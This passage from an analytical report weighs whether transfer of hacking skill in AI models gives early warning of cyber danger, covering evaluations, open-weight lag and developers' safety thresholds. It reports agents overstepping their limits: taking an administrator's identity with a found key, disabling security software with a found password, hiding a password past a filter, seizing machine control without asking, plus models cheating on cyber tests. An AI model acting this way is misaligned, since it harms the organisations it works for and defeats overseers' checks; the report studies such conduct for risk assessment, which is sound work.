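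The break-in also depended on what the models tended to do. On the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A table of success rates would hide such cheating, because a model that cheats successfully may appear more capable.

Tests of such tendencies can also give conflicting results. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to noze. In different simulations, however, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. One possible explanation is that Astra learned to stay in scope in the situation OpenAI tested but, as can happen with hacking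 skills, this behaviour did not transfer to other situations.

### Offensive actions during office work

The models at OpenAI were taking part in a hacking test. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by contrast, describes experiments in which agents were assigned ordinary office work in a simulated company, with standing instructions that didn't mention security or hacking.

In the first scenario, one agent asked another to fetch a document from an internal site. When the site denied access, the first agent didn't accept that as a reason to stop. The second agent then found a secret key in the site's source code and used it to pose as an administrator. In the second scenario, security software blocked an agent from downloading a file that contained malware. The agent found an administrator's password in a script and used it to turn off the protection.

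These agents applied security knowledge to a new purpose. In a CTF challenge, the model is told that there is something to break into, but these agents had to recognise that hacking would help. Their skills evidently did not depend on the format of a security exercise.

The instructions did encourage persistence, for example by telling agents to analyse an error and find a way to proceed. Irregular lists this as one of four contributing factors, along with broad access to tools, obstacles that resemble security puzzles, and agents pressuring each other. A company that wants its agents to finish their work may well write similar instructions, so the result is relevant to normal use.

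Irregular says that no adversarial prompting was involved, but in the third scenario a malicious user asked two agents to publish a post containing login details. After a filter blocked the post, the agents hid a password in it. This scenario is evidence of how agents respond to a harmful request, so the first two are better evidence that offensive actions can arise without one.

The experiments also don't show how common the behaviour is, because Irregular says it appeared in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but gives no rate. The behaviour has also occurred outside the laboratory, in two incidents. In February 2026, a coding agent was trying to stop a web server when it met a login barrier. It found another way to get full control of the machine and took it without asking. In the other incident, a model used access credentials that it had identified as someone else's. Neither incident required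 advanced hacking, and a stronger model could presumably do more damage in the same situation.

### How far the record supports prediction

These cases are too few to estimate how often a warning comes before an incident. Even if three incidents had occurred and a test had given warning of all three, the 95% interval for the share of incidents with a warning would run from 29% to 100%. We would also need to count warnings that no incident followed, which developers have little reason to publish.

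The known incidents are also a selective sample. Developers can monitor customers who use models on their servers, but not people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says most documented criminal use has involved models that developers run on their own servers. This may be because criminals prefer those models, or because that use is easier to detect. The commentary also cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw. Google had high confidence that they had developed the exploit with AI assistance.

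By December 2026, AI-assisted attacks had targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. Without knowing which models the attackers used and what those models contributed, we can't say whether earlier test scores would have predicted these attacks.

The larger gap is that no published study appears to have tested whether a measure of transfer predicts later abilities or incidents. The time horizons track success on a fixed collection of tasks, and the incidents show skills in use without measuring how the models acquired them. To test this, researchers could record each new model's general score, its score on familiar cyber tasks, and its gain on unfamiliar cyber tasks after practice on others. They could then check whether including that gain improves predictions of how the developer's next model performs on new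 cyber ranges. They would need to make the predictions before testing the next model, because with so few model generations it is easy to find a measure that fits past results.

### When open-weight models will follow

Some predictions don't require a theory of how skills transfer across tasks. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, so anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. If these models lag behind the leading closed ones by a steady amount of time, tests of a closed model can be used to predict what will later be available to everyone.

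In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. Lyptus separately estimated a delay of 5.7 months.

The delay depends on the kind of task, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains.

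| Open-weight model | Closest match on 70 short cyber tasks | Result on the 32-step simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About equal to Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |

Both open-weight models did worse on the long attack than their scores on short tasks would suggest. So two models with the same score on short tasks can differ in how well they combine their skills in a whole operation. AISI considers the long attack weaker evidence because it covers few scenarios. AISI also can't tell whether the open-weight models lacked cyber skills or the ability to sustain a plan.

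Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027, Help Net Security reports. The NCSC bases its forecast on a delay of four to six months. Haigh also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

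The NCSC's earlier forecasts were more cautious. In May 2025, its *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* predicted that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027 and shorten the time defenders have to fix them. The forecast was right about the direction of change, but by mid-2026 models were also finding and exploiting flaws that nobody had reported. The agency now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

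A delay of four to six months from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would end between January and March 2027. Defenders who waited for AISI's Zero Energy results, published at the start of December, would have one to three months to prepare. If long attacks are the better guide, the seven-month delay would give them until April. The longer evaluators take to build, run and report a test, the less warning it can give.

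## Arguments for and against treating transfer as a warning

No published work seems to argue directly that the transfer of hacking skill is a warning. But evaluators and policy researchers have made most of the steps separately, and together they give this argument:

1. If a model's hacking skill transfers, its successes in tests will recur on targets that nobody tested.
2. Attackers choose such targets, because evaluators can't test every live network and product.
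3. So evidence of transfer says more about what attackers could do with a model than the same number of isolated successes.

Suppose two models get the same test score, each solving 10 of 20 public challenges. One has memorized ten published solutions and can do nothing else. The other has a skill that also works on 5% of real company networks. If an attacker doesn't care which of 50 such networks they break into, and the networks are independent, the second model has a 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92% chance of being able to break into at least one. The first model has no chance.

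The first premise holds only when the new target is about as unfamiliar to the model as the targets in the test. A model that carries a skill from one CTF competition to another will probably do well in a third, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform against a monitored company network.

The second premise is true, but targets that nobody tested can still be familiar. Many attackers look for unpatched systems with well-known flaws, and near transfer is enough to exploit those. A developer who waited for far transfer would act too late to prevent such attacks.

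The conclusion also applies only when the numbers of successes are equal. One isolated success, such as a working attack on a popular browser, could be worse than modest transfer between exercises.

### General gains as a reason to test

A related argument applies even if hacking is not a separate skill. If general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy produce hacking ability, as Carlini and colleagues say they did in Mythos Preview, then a developer who sees a large general improvement in a model should expect it to be better at hacking too, and test for that.

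The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposes something similar in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It suggests that developers use the amount of computing power used in training as a first signal, then compare the new model with a reference model to see whether general ability relevant to the danger has changed materially. Three of the Forum's members also cite SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing ordinary software, as evidence about cyber ability. CSIS likewise recommends that government agencies reassess the frontier models they buy after material changes in performance.

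This argument supports only more testing, so a false alarm does little harm and the trigger can be sensitive. It is harder to say when a change is large enough to warrant testing. A general trigger would also miss a model trained intensively in exploit development, so developers would need to run the cyber tests after such training too.

### Ordinary learning and defensive uses

One objection is that all successful learning involves transfer. A model that could handle only its training examples would be useless, so harmless models transfer skills too, and transfer can't distinguish them from dangerous ones. The same skills also help defenders. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more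 than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

The point about learning is right for transfer in general, but if a model gains much more from cyber practice than from non-cyber practice, that gain is more than ordinary improvement. Training experiments don't yet show how common such gains are.

The point about defence affects how a developer should respond to a warning, but not whether the model has the ability. A developer who knows that a model can find flaws in unfamiliar software can give it to defenders first. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, accepts that software developers might be the main users of such a model and might use it to patch their own products, but warns that a large enough supply of valuable attacks could overwhelm defenders' ability to release patches. A patch also protects only the people who install it, so which side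 gains more depends partly on how fast organisations update their software, which no test of the model measures.

### Capability is only one part of risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) objects to treating test scores as measures of risk. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and what the consequences would be. A hacking benchmark identifies a hazard and gives some idea of whether the misuse would work, but it doesn't show whether attackers would adopt the model or how much damage they would do. Adoption depends on whether the model saves attackers money, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise and helps them avoid detection.

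Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. Language models write convincing phishing emails cheaply, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count dropped suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited attackers. They acknowledge that attackers might have been slow to adopt the models.

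Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models from 2024 or earlier on 100 neutrally worded questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during routine work. The models answered 90% to 99% of the questions, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. They nevertheless rated this use of chatbots as only a moderate risk, because it speeds up known techniques without letting complete novices carry out whole attacks. Their framework lists factors to consider but has no rule for weighing them, so someone else could reach a different rating from the same facts.

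Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves present the counterargument that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will find useful, so tracking abilities broadly gives early warning of which ones might become risks. They answer that researchers still have to set priorities. These positions are compatible if developers use evidence of ability to decide when to start a risk analysis, and the analysis to decide what to do.

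Transfer is also more relevant to adoption than a single score is. Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 setting up an agent and $100 on each attempt. An attack costs $10,100 if the agent's skill works on only one target, but an average of $200 if it works on 100. Transfer can therefore affect cost and scale, two of the things that Lukošiūtė and Swanda say drive adoption.

Their rating is a poor guide to current risk, because attackers have since used agents in real operations. But their general point still holds. Two models with equal transfer could pose very different risks if one were available only to selected defenders and the other could be downloaded by anyone.

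### One missing step

A skill can also transfer widely without making an attack possible. CSIS says that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens something that prevents an attacker from causing harm. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) build Google DeepMind's tests around this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They divide an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's aim, and look for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. They then ask how much a model could reduce the time, labour and knowledge that a bottleneck requires, and whether it could help repeat the attack on many targets.

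Suppose a model succeeds at six of the seven stages with probability 0.9 each, and at the seventh with probability 0.05. Its average success rate is 78%, but if the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack in only

0.9^6 × 0.05 ≈ 2.7%

of attempts. Raising all six strong stages to 0.95 would increase this to 3.7%. Raising only the weak stage by the same five points, to 0.10, would double it to 5.3%. An evaluator who saw skill transfer among the six strong stages might therefore greatly overestimate how much more dangerous the model had become.

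Rodriguez and colleagues chose which attacks and bottlenecks to test by studying more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them, including six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or help significantly with a high-impact one. That result describes an old model, but the method still applies to new ones. However, they suggest combining results from different stages into a score that may be a weighted average, and as the example shows, an average can hide the stage where the attack fails.

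The reply is that a step the model can't complete offers protection only while nothing else can complete it. In the example, a human expert who always completed the weak stage would raise the success rate from 2.7% to 53%. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, human operators and their software did much of the coordination that models did badly. The next model might also complete the step itself. The objection is therefore a good reason to measure transfer separately for each stage. Improvement at a bottleneck from practice on other tasks is a much more serious warning than an equal gain at a stage the model could already complete.

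### Harm from a narrow skill

A model might also do great harm with a skill that doesn't transfer. Karnofsky proposes two cyber *tripwires*, abilities that should trigger strong safeguards. The first is a general ability to raise a moderately resourced state's technical hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services. The second is narrower. A model would meet it by dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new flaws, even if it were bad at everything else in an attack.

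A single exploit can do widespread damage even if the model that wrote it could never write another, because an attacker can copy it and use it on every machine with the same flaw. The 2017 NotPetya attack relied largely on two exploits and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

Defenders of transfer as a warning have to concede that a lack of transfer doesn't make a model safe, and that evaluators need a separate rule for single successes on important software. But this objection is weaker against a model that keeps finding new flaws, because it must succeed on cases it hasn't seen. Its skill therefore transfers at least to similar tasks, even if that skill is useless for moving through a network.

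Karnofsky also says that finding and exploiting flaws doesn't clearly pose a major risk by itself, because a damaging attack requires much more. He thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for both of his cyber tripwires than for some others, such as those for biological weapons. He suggests testing for the narrow ability by giving vulnerability researchers early access to a model and measuring whether they find and exploit flaws much faster. This test would measure the danger directly, whether or not the skill transferred to other kinds of hacking.

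### How much a sign of transfer should change our minds

Bayes' rule tells us how far a sign of transfer should raise our estimate that a model is dangerous. If *D* means that the model is dangerous and *T* that it shows transfer, then

P(*D* | *T*) = P(*T* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*T* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*T* | not *D*) P(not *D*)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that 90 of those 100 show transfer. If half of the 900 harmless models also show it, 90 of the 540 models that show transfer are dangerous, or about 17%. If only a tenth of the harmless models show it, 90 of 180 are, or 50%. The difference comes entirely from how common transfer is among harmless models.

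The table adds a third sign that is rarer in both groups. Every row starts from a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Dangerous models that show the sign | Harmless models that show it | Chance of danger if the model shows it | Chance of danger if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 2% | 69% | 6.4% |

The kind of transfer therefore matters, although nobody has measured the real percentages. Near transfer is probably common among harmless models, as in the first row. Even the small model that Muzsai and colleagues trained showed it. If a model improves on very different cyber tasks, and improves much more on them than on non-cyber tasks, that might be more like the second row. Transfer from short exercises to whole operations might be like the third row, where an alarm is most convincing but 60% of the dangerous models don't trigger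 it.

Even if transfer is common, its absence can be useful evidence. In the first row, failing to show transfer lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.2%. Karnofsky similarly says that poor performance on a prerequisite for a dangerous ability is evidence that the model lacks that ability. This reasoning works only if the evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance.

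Whether a 17% chance of danger is enough to act on depends on the cost of acting. If a response costs *c* and would prevent harm worth *L* when the model is dangerous, it is worthwhile on average when

P(*D* | *T*) × *L* > *c*.

If the chance of harm is 17%, a precaution is worth taking only if the harm it would prevent is at least about six times its cost. If the chance is 50%, the harm must be at least twice the cost. Further testing will often meet this standard when withholding a model would not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence that a model could cause them. Even a weak sign can therefore be a good reason to start preparing.

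The calculation also depends on the starting estimate. For a leading model, 10% is probably too low now that OpenAI has judged GPT-6 Astra to be at its Critical cyber level. Starting from 50%, the first two signs would raise the estimate to 64% and 90%. Several signs from the same model may share a cause, such as better general ability, so an evaluator who treated them as independent would be overconfident.

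The example concerns whether a model is dangerous now, but an early warning has to indicate whether that model or its successor will become dangerous.

### Working backwards from the danger

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* is by Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They work backwards from a dangerous ability to its precursory capabilities, the skills that ability requires. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear safety engineers use to trace how an accident could develop. In their illustration, a thief needs to open locks to empty a vault. Opening locks requires skill with tools, which in turn requires hand-eye coordination.

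In Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Pistillo and Stix arrange such skills in zones of increasing danger. They want developers to report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as tests reveal it, before releasing the model. They say this would give clearer early warning and make it easier for developers to agree on when to act.

Waiting for a skill closer to the danger reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond. In the thief example, hand-eye coordination appears early but is so common that treating it as a warning would cause many false alarms. The ability to open locks is a better sign, but a thief who has it is already close to being able to break into the vault.

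A training experiment could connect precursory capabilities to transfer, though the two are different concepts. If researchers trained a model on a supposed precursor and it then improved at the dangerous task, or learned that task faster, that would be evidence of a real link between the two capabilities. Pistillo and Stix propose a policy and do not report such an experiment. Their detailed example, which they offer only as an illustration, concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

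A model's lack of a precursor skill is reassuring only if every route to an attack requires that skill. Such necessary skills may also be hard to find, because most attacks have alternative routes. An attacker who can't exploit a server may be able to log in with a stolen password. Rodriguez and colleagues kept their exploitation challenges narrow partly to prevent that kind of shortcut.

Pistillo considers practical objections in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*. Researchers may understand AI abilities too poorly to break them into parts, and experts may never agree on the parts. New abilities may also appear faster than standards bodies can respond, since an international standard usually takes about three years. Pistillo replies that experts could start with the skills they agree on, and that the Frontier Model Forum could reach an initial consensus faster.

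The objection about time looks stronger now. A three-year process that began when Pistillo's paper appeared in January 2025 would finish in early 2028, well after OpenAI judged a model to be at its Critical level. The Forum has made some progress towards an initial list. Its 2026 report names five tasks as strong indicators of danger: planning attacks, discovering new exploits, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges and attacking a hardened target autonomously. But it presents them as a group to consider together, not as a sequence in which each skill requires the one before.

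### What safety policies measure

The Forum's report gives the cyber thresholds in six companies' safety policies as of January 2026. The table summarises them, but it includes only the highest of Microsoft's four levels and omits a Meta threshold for fraud.

| Company | What the threshold requires | Does it require more than one isolated success? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Yes, enough to remove limits on the scale of attacks |
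| OpenAI, Critical | Building working attacks on unknown flaws without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Yes, the first route requires success on many hardened critical systems |
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Only if the harm depends on it |
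| Meta | Automatically taking over a well-protected company network, or reliably exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular software | Yes for the second, which requires reliability |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helping a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or experts develop novel attacks on hardened targets | Partly, since novel attacks go beyond known examples |
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Partly, since the flaws must be new |

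None of these thresholds lists transfer as a trigger. Several require something close to it, because a model can't find new flaws just by remembering old ones. But all the thresholds depend only on what a model or its user can achieve, regardless of what the model learned from. A model that had practised every relevant kind of attack separately would cross the same threshold as one that had practised a single kind and transferred the skill to the rest.

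This makes sense for deciding on safeguards, but whether abilities come from transfer or separate practice matters more for predicting what the next model will be able to do. If each ability came from separate practice, a developer could expect new abilities mainly in the areas where it adds practice. But if skills transfer widely, practice in one area could produce dangerous abilities in areas the developer hadn't planned to test.

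The Frontier Model Forum says no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should combine evidence from several. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how test performance translates into risk. Evidence of transfer would help with the second question by showing whether a model that succeeds in a test is likely to succeed elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's tests come closer than a simple success rate to measuring how much a model helps attackers, because Rodriguez and colleagues focus on the resources needed at an attack's bottlenecks. They also wrote new challenges to avoid testing models on problems from their training data. But the tests don't measure whether practice at one stage of an attack improves performance at another.

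Anthropic's position on cyber thresholds is less clear. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists thresholds in Anthropic's policy for weapons of mass destruction and for autonomous AI research, but doesn't mention one for cyber. The Forum does list one. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026, so neither description is a reliable guide to what would trigger safeguards now.

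OpenAI's two levels, both of which it applied in 2026, give the clearest example of thresholds in use. The first route to the Critical level comes closest to requiring broad transfer, because a model must produce working attacks on many hardened critical systems. Evaluators can test only some of those systems, so to conclude that a model meets this part of the definition, they have to assume it would also succeed on the others. The definition doesn't specify what evidence would justify that assumption.
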